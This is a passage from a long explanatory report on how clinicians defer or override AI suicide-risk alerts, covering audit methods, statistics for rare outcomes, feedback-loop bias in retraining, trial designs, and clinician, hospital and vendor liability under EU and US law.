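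Feedback can also turn clinicians against the model. In earlier experiments by Dietvorst's team, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred human forecasts, even after seeing the algorithm do better. But in the 2018 paper's third experiment, everyone could adjust the forecasts in the second round, and over 80% kept using the model in some form after learning how large its errors had been. Being able to override the model might likewise help clinicians tolerate false positives, but nobody has tested this with suicide-risk scores.

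The most useful feedback would cover what the clinician can learn within days. The psychiatrist who deferred calls to the bus driver should hear that the score doubled on day 12 and that her deputy found new suicidal thoughts. A doctor who reported wrong data should hear whether staff corrected it. These messages should go to the clinician before they go to a manager, so she can learn from them without having to defend herself. If a patient dies during a deferral, a colleague should tell her in person.

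## Auditing overrides for safety

Feedback about individual patients helps a psychiatrist learn, but a health system has to audit overrides to find out whether its deferrals are safe. Staff log every override, count them in useful groups, review a sample of charts, follow up the patients and fix the problems they find. Most of these methods come from medication alerts, which researchers have audited for years.

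### The five steps

The log should include every flag, even those nobody overrode, so that staff can calculate what share of flags clinicians defer. For each flag, it should show whether the clinician acted, dismissed the alert, deferred monitoring or did nothing. The last category matters because the records at Kaiser Permanente Washington did not show whether clinicians had judged a patient safe or overlooked the flag. The log should also include the date of each activation, renewal, expiry and re-trigger.

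Analysts then count overrides by reason, site, clinician and patient group. If staff defer 20% of flagged patients who speak English and 35% of those who need an interpreter, some of the second group may have been interviewed without an interpreter. Counts for a single clinician are much less informative. If 20 psychiatrists each have ten flagged patients, and all of them would defer 40% of such patients in the long run, about three of the 20 will defer six or more of their ten by chance.

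Chart review can show whether overrides made sense. Slight and colleagues sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Such a sample can reveal problems but not how common they are among all clinicians. A clinic should therefore review both a random sample and a targeted one, and report the results separately. The targeted sample might cover repeated renewals and deferrals soon after a suicide attempt. Reviewers should not know the patient's outcome, because a reasonable deferral can look reckless once they know that the patient later attempted suicide.

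Follow-up should cover every patient whose monitoring was deferred for a fixed period, such as 90 days from the start of the deferral, even if the deferral ended early. Staff will need emergency records and death registers as well as their own notes, since a patient who has stopped coming may have attempted suicide without their knowledge. The last step is to assign someone to fix each problem by a deadline, then repeat the counts after the fix.

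### What a high override rate can mean

Override rates for drug-safety alerts in published studies run from 49% to 96%. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) attributes such rates partly to the number and quality of alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding false alerts can become a habit that carries over to true ones. Clinicians may therefore override alerts at first because the model is bad and later out of carelessness, and the override rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

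A high override rate may also reflect good judgement. Slight and colleagues chose to study the prescribers with the highest override rates, yet judged 338 of their 496 overrides (68%) appropriate.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, list five causes of an override. The clinician may know something missing from the record, disagree with the advice, lack time, be following a local protocol, or lack the skill to follow the recommendation. In suicide prevention, a family doctor who has never written a safety plan might defer outreach because she dreads what the patient will tell her. She needs training, and changing the model would not help. Singh and colleagues also describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, so a very low override rate is worth reviewing too.

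Chart review is worth the effort because the quality of an override seems to matter for patients. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, researchers have found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones. Slight and colleagues studied risk rather than actual harm. Of the overrides they judged inappropriate, about 29% put the patient at greater risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and 22% at greater risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. An unjustified deferral of suicide-risk monitoring can harm a patient less directly than a drug interaction does, by removing a chance to help, and these findings don't show how often that happens.

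### Why attempts and deaths cannot judge a clinic

Suppose a clinic has deferred monitoring 200 times and no patient has attempted suicide during a deferral. If the true risk per deferral is *p*, the probability of seeing no attempts in *n* deferrals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

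The clinic recorded no suicide attempts after 200 deferrals. By the rule of three, that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3/200, or 1.5%. A single attempt would also leave the rate uncertain, because one in 200 is compatible with anything from about 0.01% to 2.8%.

The Vanderbilt trial of two alert designs recorded no attempts within 30 days of its 596 flagged visits, which puts an upper limit of about 0.5% on the attempt rate. This is not evidence that deferrals are safe, because nobody had paused monitoring for these visits. The model had estimated a risk of at least 2% at each visit, so about 12 attempts would be expected if its estimates were right. Clinicians documented assessments at only 74 of the visits, so prevention is unlikely to explain the difference. Either the model overestimated risk in these clinics or the records missed attempts.

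Deaths are rarer still. About 0.054% of patients flagged by the original REACH VET model in 2018 died by suicide within a month. A health system would need more than 5,500 month-long deferrals without a death just to show that its deferred patients were no more likely to die than those flagged patients.

Comparing two clinics takes even more data than judging one. Each clinic would need about 4,700 deferrals to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attempt rates of 1% and 0.5%. Health systems can pool their data to reach such numbers, but only if they define deferrals and attempts the same way. In the meantime, staff should investigate each attempt or death during a deferral to look for mistakes they can correct.

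### Measures a clinic can use

Process measures show whether staff took the steps that make a deferral reasonable. These steps are far more common than suicide attempts, so a clinic can estimate their rate from fewer cases. If 170 of 200 deferrals had a completed assessment, the clinic's true rate is probably between 79% and 89%, which is precise enough to act on. No study has tested the following measures for suicide-risk deferrals.

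| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deferrals with a completed assessment | Share of deferrals with a finished C-SSRS form from the previous seven days | Staff may fill in the form without a real interview |
| Deferrals past expiry | Share of deferrals in which alerts or outreach did not resume on the expiry date | Alerts may resume on time without anyone reading them |
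| Time to reassessment after a re-trigger | Share of patients whom staff reassess within one day and within three days | A median leaves out patients whom nobody reached |
| Renewals without new evidence | Share of renewals with no new interview | Staff may copy the old answers into a new form |
| Flags with no recorded response | Share of flags that nobody acted on, dismissed or deferred | Clinicians may dismiss alerts just to lower the figure |

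The median time to reassessment among reassessed patients leaves out anyone staff never reached. If re-triggers end ten deferrals, and staff reassess six patients within a day but never reach the other four, that median is under a day. Counting all ten patients shows that only 60% were reassessed within a day and that the clinic still needs to find four.

Clinicians may work towards any measure managers use to rank them, so the chart reviewers should check a few of the completed forms against the notes from the same day. A clinic could also ask some patients whether anyone talked with them about suicide at their appointment.

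### Finding faults in clinicians' comments

Angry comments from clinicians can reveal faults that the counts miss. A student at Partners HealthCare in Massachusetts noticed that some override comments were furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then tested, in *Cranky comments*, whether such comments could identify broken alerts. These alerts used fixed rules, such as warning the doctor if a patient's potassium was low, not machine learning.

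Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments per rule and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if it had fired even once when, under its own logic, it should not have. Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken and another 13 had left out something important that was in the chart. Together, these 75 made up more than a quarter of all active rules.

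One rule warned about low potassium in patients who took the heart drug digoxin. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After staff corrected it, its weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. One doctor commented "you are stupid" on another rule, which prompted doctors to prescribe a beta blocker to patients who already took one called carvedilol. The software had filed carvedilol in a different drug class.

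Aaron and colleagues compared three ways to decide which rules to investigate first. About 12 of 20 randomly chosen rules would have been faulty.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with words or punctuation from a list of "cranky" signs | 16 | 0.723 |
| A simple text classifier trained on hand-labelled comments | 17 | 0.738 |

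The tone of the comments was helpful, but their number was not. The word list did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so the hospital group chose to have staff read all of them. Its software team now gets a daily email with the cranky ones highlighted.

Reviewing override comments misses faulty rules that nobody comments on, and it may not find a subtle fault in a risk model, because a doctor can't see that a score of 4% should have been 2%. Comments are more likely to reveal errors a doctor can recognize, such as an alert that overlooks the carvedilol her patient already takes, an overdose recorded in the wrong patient's chart, or an alert sent to the wrong person.

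*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a badly designed alert that prompted hospital nurses to request a suicide assessment. The alert relied on diagnoses such as depression from the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission, and nurses could not act from within it. If nurses kept overriding such an alert, auditors who looked only at override rates would wrongly blame the nurses for a problem with its design.

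### How overrides distort estimates of accuracy

Once staff act on a risk model's scores, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. If a flag leads to a phone call and the call prevents a suicide attempt, the records show a high score and no attempt, as they would for a false positive. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) pointed out that a model will seem to get worse faster when the model and the resulting care are more effective.

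Deferrals complicate this further because they remove the prompt for some patients but not others. In the following invented example, clinicians correctly defer patients who are at lower risk than the rest, and outreach prevents half of the suicide attempts among the patients who receive it.

| Group | Patients | Attempts if nobody got outreach | Attempts in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred, no outreach | 200 | 8 (4%) | 8 (4%) |
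| Not deferred, outreach | 800 | 48 (6%) | 24 (3%) |
| All flagged patients | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) | 32 (3.2%) |

An analyst who saw only the last column would mistakenly conclude that the clinicians had deferred the wrong patients and that the model exaggerated the risk. An analyst can also judge deferrals too favorably. If a psychiatrist defers outreach because she has just treated the patient herself, her care may prevent an attempt, and the analyst will attribute the good outcome to the deferral.

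Retraining the model on such records builds the distortion into it. In a simulation by Vaid and colleagues based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, the specificity of a model that predicted deaths fell by 9 to 39 percent after retraining (HealthDay, 2023). The researchers recommended that hospitals track how and when predictions influence decisions (I.M. Matters, 2023). An override log partly does this by showing the days on which outreach was running for each patient.

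In intensive care, the distortion can make a model look better than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts that 9% will survive, so doctors do not offer them a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The patients die, the prediction seems correct, and a retrained model predicts even lower survival. Suicide prevention has the opposite problem, because successful outreach makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

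One proposed remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients whose care the model does not influence. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data on patients treated without it. For suicide risk, this would mean calculating these patients' scores and showing them to nobody, even when they are high, which is hard to justify if outreach prevents attempts.

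Randomised trial data avoid part of this problem. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, show that patients randomly assigned to no intervention give an unbiased estimate of a model's AUC, whereas using every patient in the trial does not. If half the patients get the intervention, comparisons between two untreated patients make up only a quarter of the weight in the result. A model can even look worse than a less accurate one if it ranks highest the patients whom outreach helps most, because outreach prevents the events the model predicted.

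Chen and colleagues also use data on treated patients, reweighting these patients to resemble those who would or would not have had the event without treatment. In tests on synthetic and real data, this selected the better model more consistently than using untreated patients alone. But the method requires estimates of each patient's untreated risk and of how much the intervention helps them, and both are hard to make when events are as rare as suicide attempts.

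Other new methods need less data but stronger assumptions. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) bounds how much good or harm an untested model could do. It assumes that a correct prediction does not make the patient's outcome worse, which can fail when physicians act against the prediction, as they do in an override. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that causal methods for monitoring models can be complex and may need studies before monitoring begins. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to test only whether predictions change outcomes at all.

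A health system that allows deferrals could measure their effects more cleanly by continuing outreach for a random one in ten of the patients whose outreach clinicians want to defer. These patients would get the usual care, so nobody would lose help for the sake of the data. Clinicians would have to agree in advance and be able to exempt patients who would find the calls frightening. After enough deferrals, comparing patients whose outreach was deferred with those whose outreach continued would show how much harm, if any, the deferrals caused.

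### Why a recorded reason is not a label for retraining

To retrain a risk model, developers need labels that record which patients attempted suicide. Clinicians' reasons for deferring or activating monitoring can't replace these labels, even though suicide attempts are rare and the reasons are available immediately. For example, a psychiatrist who defers monitoring and chooses "Assessment already done" does not necessarily think the model's flag was wrong.

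A psychiatrist may pause the calls for a patient who is still at high risk, because she has already done what they would have prompted. If developers labelled him low risk, the model would learn that patients who have just seen a psychiatrist about suicide are safe. Even when a clinician records "Low risk" as the reason, that is only a prediction, and clinicians' predictions are weak. A model trained on them would imitate clinicians, including their mistakes, and would be much less useful as a second opinion.

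Many recorded reasons also contain no usable information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides in two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians gave no reason for 38% of them, and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 68% were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

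Singh and colleagues, at the company Altitude, are more optimistic about training on overrides. They propose giving more weight to clinicians who are more skilled in the relevant area. The weight is β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's estimated skill from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are positive constants. In their hypothetical example, 70% of clinicians reject a good heart-failure treatment because they have never started a patient on it. A model that counted everyone equally would learn to stop recommending the treatment, whereas the weights would let the experienced minority outweigh the majority.

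Skill is difficult to measure. Singh and colleagues' system estimates it from how well a model of good advice predicts the clinician's choices, but the system learns what good advice is from those same choices. They recognise that this is circular and could entrench clinicians' shared prejudices, so they check the result against patient outcomes. That may work for blood pressure, which doctors can measure every month, but suicide attempts are too rare to provide the same check. The proposal has not yet been validated, even for chronic diseases.

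If a model wrongly learns from overrides to stop flagging a certain kind of patient, clinicians can no longer override those flags, so no new override data will reveal the mistake. Suppose doctors often defer monitoring for older men who say they are fine, and the model learns to leave them out. The override rate would fall and the audit results would improve, even though nobody was asking these men about suicide. To guard against this, staff could assess a random sample of patients whom the old model would have flagged but the new one does not.

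Developers can still use recorded reasons to improve a model by finding incorrect data, missing facts such as an eviction, and clinics where the model works badly. They should verify each problem and then train the corrected model on what happened to patients, keeping in mind the distortions described above.

### Statistical alarms for overrides

A clinic that reviews its figures once a year may discover a problem eleven months late. Reacting to every bad month would waste time on chance variation. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard compromise. Each month, staff add the amount by which a count exceeds an allowance, and they never let the total fall below zero:

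*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

*x*ₜ is this month's count, *k* is the allowance and *S*ₜ is the running total. Suppose a clinic makes a similar number of deferrals every month and expects about three of them to lack a completed assessment. It sets the allowance at four and investigates when the total passes five. Counts of 3, 5, 6, 5 and 6 give totals of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6, so the alarm comes in the fifth month. Even the highest of these counts is not unusual by itself, since a clinic that averages three will have six or more about one month in 12. These settings are illustrative, and a clinic should test several on its past data to see how many false alarms they produce.

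Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose using CUSUM to supervise AI assistants that arrange care, for example by sending referrals to nursing homes. Separate software checks each action the assistant proposes and can veto it. A cluster of vetoes automatically reduces what the assistant may do without human approval. These vetoes are not clinician overrides, but the design also sets a ceiling on the override rate. If overrides exceed it, staff try a new threshold silently and adopt it only after clinicians have reviewed the results.

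If the checking software stopped rejecting anything, Wu and colleagues would also investigate. The same approach suits a clinic that suddenly stops deferring, because its clinicians may have stopped reading the alerts. ClinGuard has run only on retrospective and synthetic data, and a trial at Duke Health is still in planning.

Two other proposals are equally untested for this purpose. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes recording every exchange between an expert and an AI system in eight standard fields, two of which show whether the expert overrode the advice and what they chose instead. Institutions could then look for types of task where the advice tends to go wrong. The records would be used to govern the AI system, not to retrain it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs in real time from people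 who review combined data over days or weeks. A psychiatrist who defers monitoring does the first job, and someone else needs paid time to do the second.

### A trial of deferral rules

A trial of deferral should randomise clinics instead of patients, because being able to defer may change how a clinician responds to all her flags. Clinicians in half the clinics would only be able to dismiss alerts, while those in the other half could also defer monitoring after a completed assessment, with an expiry date, continued scoring and a re-trigger. Both groups would use the same model, threshold and assessment form.

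The main outcome could be the share of flagged patients in whom staff find suicidal thoughts on a structured assessment, from a week before the flag to two weeks after it. The week before is included so that a deferral doesn't count against a psychiatrist who defers because she has just done the assessment. The analysis should cover every flagged patient in each clinic, deferred or not. Comparing only deferred patients with the rest would repeat the error in the invented example above.

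Patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so a trial that randomises clinics needs more people than one that randomises individual patients. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how alike they are. With 100 flagged patients per clinic and ρ = 0.01, the sample size roughly doubles. The table uses assumed rates to show the sample size needed for an 80% chance of a clear answer.

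| Question | Assumed rates | Patients per group | Clinics per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do staff find more patients with suicidal thoughts? | 4% without deferral, 6% with it | About 3,700 | 37 |
| Can the trial rule out a rise of one percentage point in attempts within 90 days? | 3% in both groups | About 9,100 | 91 |

Only a very large health system, or several together, could answer the second question. A smaller trial should still record suicide attempts and deaths, and an independent board should be able to stop it. If the trial finds no difference in these outcomes, its organisers should not describe that as proof of safety.

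In clinics that allow deferral, the software could also randomly set the deferral to seven or 30 days for patients who have a safety plan and a booked appointment. Researchers would then compare how soon staff notice that a patient has got worse under each length. The comparison would exclude patients whose clinicians consider 30 days too long.

Health systems that cannot randomise patients could compare those just above the model's threshold with those just below it, who should be almost the same apart from the flag. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change during the study. The method measures the effect of being assigned to an intervention, whether or not the patient receives it, so frequent deferrals would make outreach look less effective than it is. It also assumes that clinicians do not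 manipulate the model's inputs. Clinicians who can activate monitoring openly have less reason to add a diagnosis just to push a patient above the threshold.

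## Who is accountable for an override

Auditors look for patterns across hundreds of deferrals, but when a patient comes to harm, a court or an inquiry examines a single deferral and asks who should have acted differently.

Suppose the bus driver's case had gone worse. As before, her psychiatrist interviewed her, agreed on a safety plan with her and paused pop-ups and outreach for 30 days. This time, her score rose only to 5.3% on day 12, below the 5.4% that would have ended the deferral, so nobody called her after her husband left. On day 16 she took an overdose. She survived with permanent liver damage and sued the psychiatrist, the hospital that runs the clinic and the vendor that sold the hospital the risk model.

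### What the clinician, hospital and vendor answer for

Madeira, Águas and colleagues argue in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (2026) that each party should answer for the risks it controls and could have prevented. The vendor controls the model's design, its testing and the claims made for it. The hospital controls training, local testing, workflow and who receives the alerts. The psychiatrist controls how she interprets the score for this patient. This is a proposal for Europe, not settled law, but it helps sort out who is accountable in the bus driver's case.

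On the facts so far, nobody has obviously failed. The psychiatrist assessed the patient properly, and any threshold for restarting monitoring will miss some patients who fall just below it. This judgment would change if investigators found something more.

| What investigators find | Who mainly answers for it |
|---|---|
| The psychiatrist gave an interview as her reason but never did one | The psychiatrist |
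| The hospital chose the re-trigger without trying it on past scores | The hospital |
| The score did pass 5.4%, but the alert went to the psychiatrist while she was on leave | The hospital, and the psychiatrist too if she had to name a deputy and did not |
| A software update had stopped the nightly scoring | The vendor, and the hospital too if its staff ignored a warning |
| The hospital made staff use an opaque model that it had never tested on its own patients | The hospital, and perhaps the vendor |

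Investigators could find several of these at once. Madeira and colleagues expect such mixed cases to be common.

### Negligence and the bus driver

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. The duty is easy to prove here because the psychiatrist was treating her.

A court decides whether the psychiatrist breached her duty by comparing her with a competent psychiatrist in the same circumstances. A wrong prediction alone does not prove a breach. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that who makes this comparison differs between countries. American jurors usually choose between experts hired by each side, while German courts appoint their own expert, whose opinion often settles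 the matter. In *Notes on psychiatrist liability around the world regarding suicide*, Saya, Albanesi and colleagues (2025) found the rules on patient suicide so varied that they warn against generalising.

The court will also ask whether the psychiatrist could have foreseen the overdose. She can't claim she had no warning, because she saw a score of 2.6%. But if that score is accurate, about 97 of every 100 patients who receive it will not attempt suicide in the next month, and her interview was reassuring. The court should judge whether her precautions suited the risk she knew about on day 0, before the husband left. She has a strong defence because she had agreed a safety plan, booked an appointment and kept the scoring on.

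Causation may be the hardest part for the patient to prove. Suppose that 4% of similar patients attempt suicide if nobody calls them, and 3% if somebody does. If calls never provoke an attempt, the probability that a call would have prevented a particular attempt is

(0.04 − 0.03) / 0.04 = 25%

Many courts require a patient to show that better care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Group figures alone would meet that standard only if calls cut the risk by more than half. The evaluation of REACH VET could not isolate the effect of the calls, so her lawyer would need evidence about her in particular, such as her sister's testimony that she was longing for someone to ask how she was. Some American states also compensate patients for losing a substantial chance of a better outcome.

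### How a recorded reason can help or hurt

The psychiatrist's note is her best evidence of what she knew and did on day 0, but it also proves that she saw the warning. Without the note, a jury would see only a high score, a decision to pause the calls and an overdose.

Doctors are aware of this. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one physician worried that recording whether they had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice could affect their liability. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stroud, Curtis and colleagues interviewed 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors in 2022. One family doctor imagined a case almost identical to the bus driver's, in which a tool flags a patient, the doctor talks to him and judges that he is not acutely suicidal, and he then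 kills himself.

Leaving the reason blank would not protect the psychiatrist, since the software logs the deferral anyway. But a careless reason can be worse than none, because if she had written "Low risk, will monitor" and then did not monitor the patient, the patient's lawyer could use the note to show that she knew what she should have done. She should never edit the note after the overdose, and should put anything she wants to add in a new, dated entry.

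A written hospital policy gives the psychiatrist further support. Several doctors in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) valued their hospital's backing when an AI recommendation departed from professional guidelines but matched hospital policy. If the policy allows a 30-day deferral after an interview, a safety plan and a booked appointment, she can show she met each condition. The policy would not excuse plainly poor care. Another participant in the study compared the AI tool's advice to a colleague's opinion, which a doctor must still weigh against accepted professional standards.

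### What mock jurors decided

Few negligence cases about medical AI have reached court, so researchers present hypothetical ones to members of the public. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one invented case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain and the patient sued.

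| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI system also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI system found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI system made the radiologist look much worse. Information about the system's mistakes helped the defence. When the radiologist and the system had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the system's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. The psychiatrist's lawyer should therefore explain how few patients with a score of 2.6% go on to attempt suicide.

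The same team later tested whether the timing of the radiologist's reading mattered. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read a case in which the AI system had correctly flagged a scan. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. This is a legal argument for letting a psychiatrist record her own findings before she sees the exact score.

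Tacconelli and colleagues used a different case, in which a cancer patient was harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Advice and response | Dose the patient received | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
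|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Non-standard | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | Non-standard | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose went against both the AI system and normal practice, so we need to compare doctors who gave the same dose to isolate the effect of rejecting the advice. American participants rated the doctor about 0.4 points lower for rejecting it, whichever dose the patient received. This difference was modest, and every average rating was above the midpoint of 4. The American results broadly replicated those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

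The chemotherapy study has weaknesses. Its data date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers excluded more than 2,100 of the 4,961 participants for reasons set in advance, such as failing attention checks. German doctors stood in for court experts, but many may have lacked an expert's experience.

None of these experiments involved suicide risk. A bleed is visible on the scan, so jurors can see that the AI system was right and the radiologist was wrong. A score of 2.6% is not a prediction that the bus driver will attempt suicide, so her overdose doesn't prove that the psychiatrist misread anything. Jurors may also judge a doctor differently when the injury results from the patient's own act. Only one doctor was on trial in each case, so the experiments don't show how jurors would divide blame among a psychiatrist, a hospital and a vendor.

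### The law in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act regulates how AI systems are built and used, but it does not determine who pays after an injury. A hospital can comply with the Act and still be negligent. Madeira and colleagues point out that a psychiatrist can meet the standard of care by overriding a fully compliant tool that does not suit her patient.

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a suicide-risk model will probably be one. Clinical prediction software is often a medical device under EU law, and the Act generally treats AI systems that are medical devices as high-risk. It also lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, consider clinical decision support and triage tools likely to count as high-risk.

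These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage model in an emergency department could therefore face the earlier date, and an outpatient model the later one. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties, so the August 2026 date given by Dennstädt and colleagues and by Madeira and colleagues is wrong. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and would take effect three days later.

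The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the things that can make a system high-risk. The definition now depends on the vendor's stated purpose and excludes systems meant only for service efficiency. A vendor might describe its model as a way to organise call lists to avoid high-risk status, but this should not work if the model is itself a medical device.

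| Duty for high-risk systems | Who has it | What it means for deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can disregard or override its output | Vendor | Clinicians must be able to reject a score. The Act does not mention 30-day pauses |
| Record events automatically | Vendor | The log can show each score and re-trigger |
| Keep those logs for at least six months | Hospital | Patients often sue later than that, so the hospital should keep them longer |
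| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | Hospital | A psychiatrist who may override but has no time to assess patients lacks support |
| Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Hospital | Staff need a way to report a fault found after an overdose |

An organisation that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever limit applies. Many hospitals have a lot to do before the new dates. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

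The bus driver would rely on other laws for compensation. A revised EU directive on product liability covers software and psychological harm, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. She would have to prove that the vendor's product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the vendor was careless. If the vendor withheld evidence, or if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, a court could in some circumstances presume that the product was defective. The directive would not help her if the model worked properly and the hospital had chosen a bad re-trigger. She would then need her own country's negligence law, because the European Commission listed its proposal for common rules on AI negligence for withdrawal in 2025.

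### The law in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets several conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The FDA publishes guidance on how it interprets these conditions.

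An override button alone does not satisfy that condition. A psychiatrist who can reject a score may still be unable to work out how the model reached it, especially if the model uses 650 predictors. A short list of risk factors may not be enough either. Before buying a model, a hospital should ask the vendor to state in writing whether the product is exempt and why, citing the FDA's current guidance.

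States have begun to make their own rules. Illinois has prohibited AI therapy, according to an official August 2025 announcement cited in AJMC (2026), but its law still lets licensed professionals use AI to draft treatment recommendations if they review and approve them. A risk score that prompts a telephone call may not count as a treatment recommendation. Even if it does, a duty to review the score does not settle how long a clinician may pause monitoring.

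### Should accreditors require AI in emergency departments?

In May 2026, trainee psychiatrists in a US national competition debated whether accrediting bodies should require emergency departments to use AI to sort patients by suicide risk. Psychiatric Times' *Requiring AI-Driven Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings* (2026) sets out both sides. The motion was not a proposal from the Joint Commission, which already requires validated screening for patients with behavioural health conditions.

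Supporters argue that clinicians predict suicide attempts poorly in emergency departments and rarely have time to read the whole record, although they are supposed to. A model could read it for them. Requiring hospitals to use one would also push them to replace outdated record systems. Supporters also think an algorithm's errors are easier to find and correct than the inconsistent judgement of hundreds of clinicians.

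Opponents answer that the research is too weak to justify a mandate. They cite a 2025 assessment of 23 earlier reviews, which rated only 4% of them as highly rigorous. They also point out that most flags would be false positives, and that in an emergency department a false positive could lead to an involuntary hospital stay.

Both sides use some weak evidence. Supporters cite REACH VET, an outreach programme with no proven effect on deaths. Opponents warn that AI "hallucinates" up to 94% of the time, a figure from a test of how AI search engines cite news articles. It doesn't apply to a model that calculates a risk score, because that kind of model doesn't write text. The opponents' case is still stronger for now. Better prediction is a good reason to run trials in emergency departments, but a national requirement should wait for evidence that patients benefit.

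Even a requirement that formally allowed overrides could also make them riskier for clinicians. Once every accredited hospital had to use a model, a patient's lawyer could more easily argue that acting on its flags was standard care. In the chemotherapy experiment, every group rated the doctor lowest, or tied for lowest, when the doctor rejected AI advice that matched standard care.

If inspectors counted how many flagged patients staff assessed or admitted, every deferral would look like a failure, and managers would discourage even sensible ones. A safer rule would require hospitals to respond to each flag but accept a deferral with a recorded reason as a response. The rule should also let a hospital switch off a model that performs badly on its own patients.

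### Does an override right shift blame to clinicians?

Opponents of the mandate also object that if clinicians must dismiss warnings, they take on the legal risk for each dismissal, while the system that produced the false alarms is not blamed. A vendor could then sell a poor model and defend it by saying that the clinician always had the final decision.

Lack of time makes this worse. Suppose a psychiatrist gets 12 flags a week and a proper assessment takes 20 minutes, so she needs four hours. If her hospital gives her two, she can properly assess only half of the patients, yet her name will be on every flag she closes. Some clinicians also have nothing to offer the patients who are flagged. One family doctor told Stroud and colleagues that a tool which recommends a counsellor does no good if no counsellor is available.

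Fear of blame can also change how clinicians treat patients. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively. A psychiatrist who fears blame may leave monitoring on for everyone, or admit a patient who would be better off at home. *Explainability matters* (2025) notes that following the machine appears to be the legally safer choice, which gives clinicians another reason not to use their own judgement.

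Defenders of the right to override reply that without it, clinicians would still be responsible for their patients' care but less able to act on what they know. The psychiatrist would have to let strangers telephone a man who believes people are spying on him. With the right to override, she can prevent those calls. She can also reject a score based on another patient's overdose without first persuading a manager.

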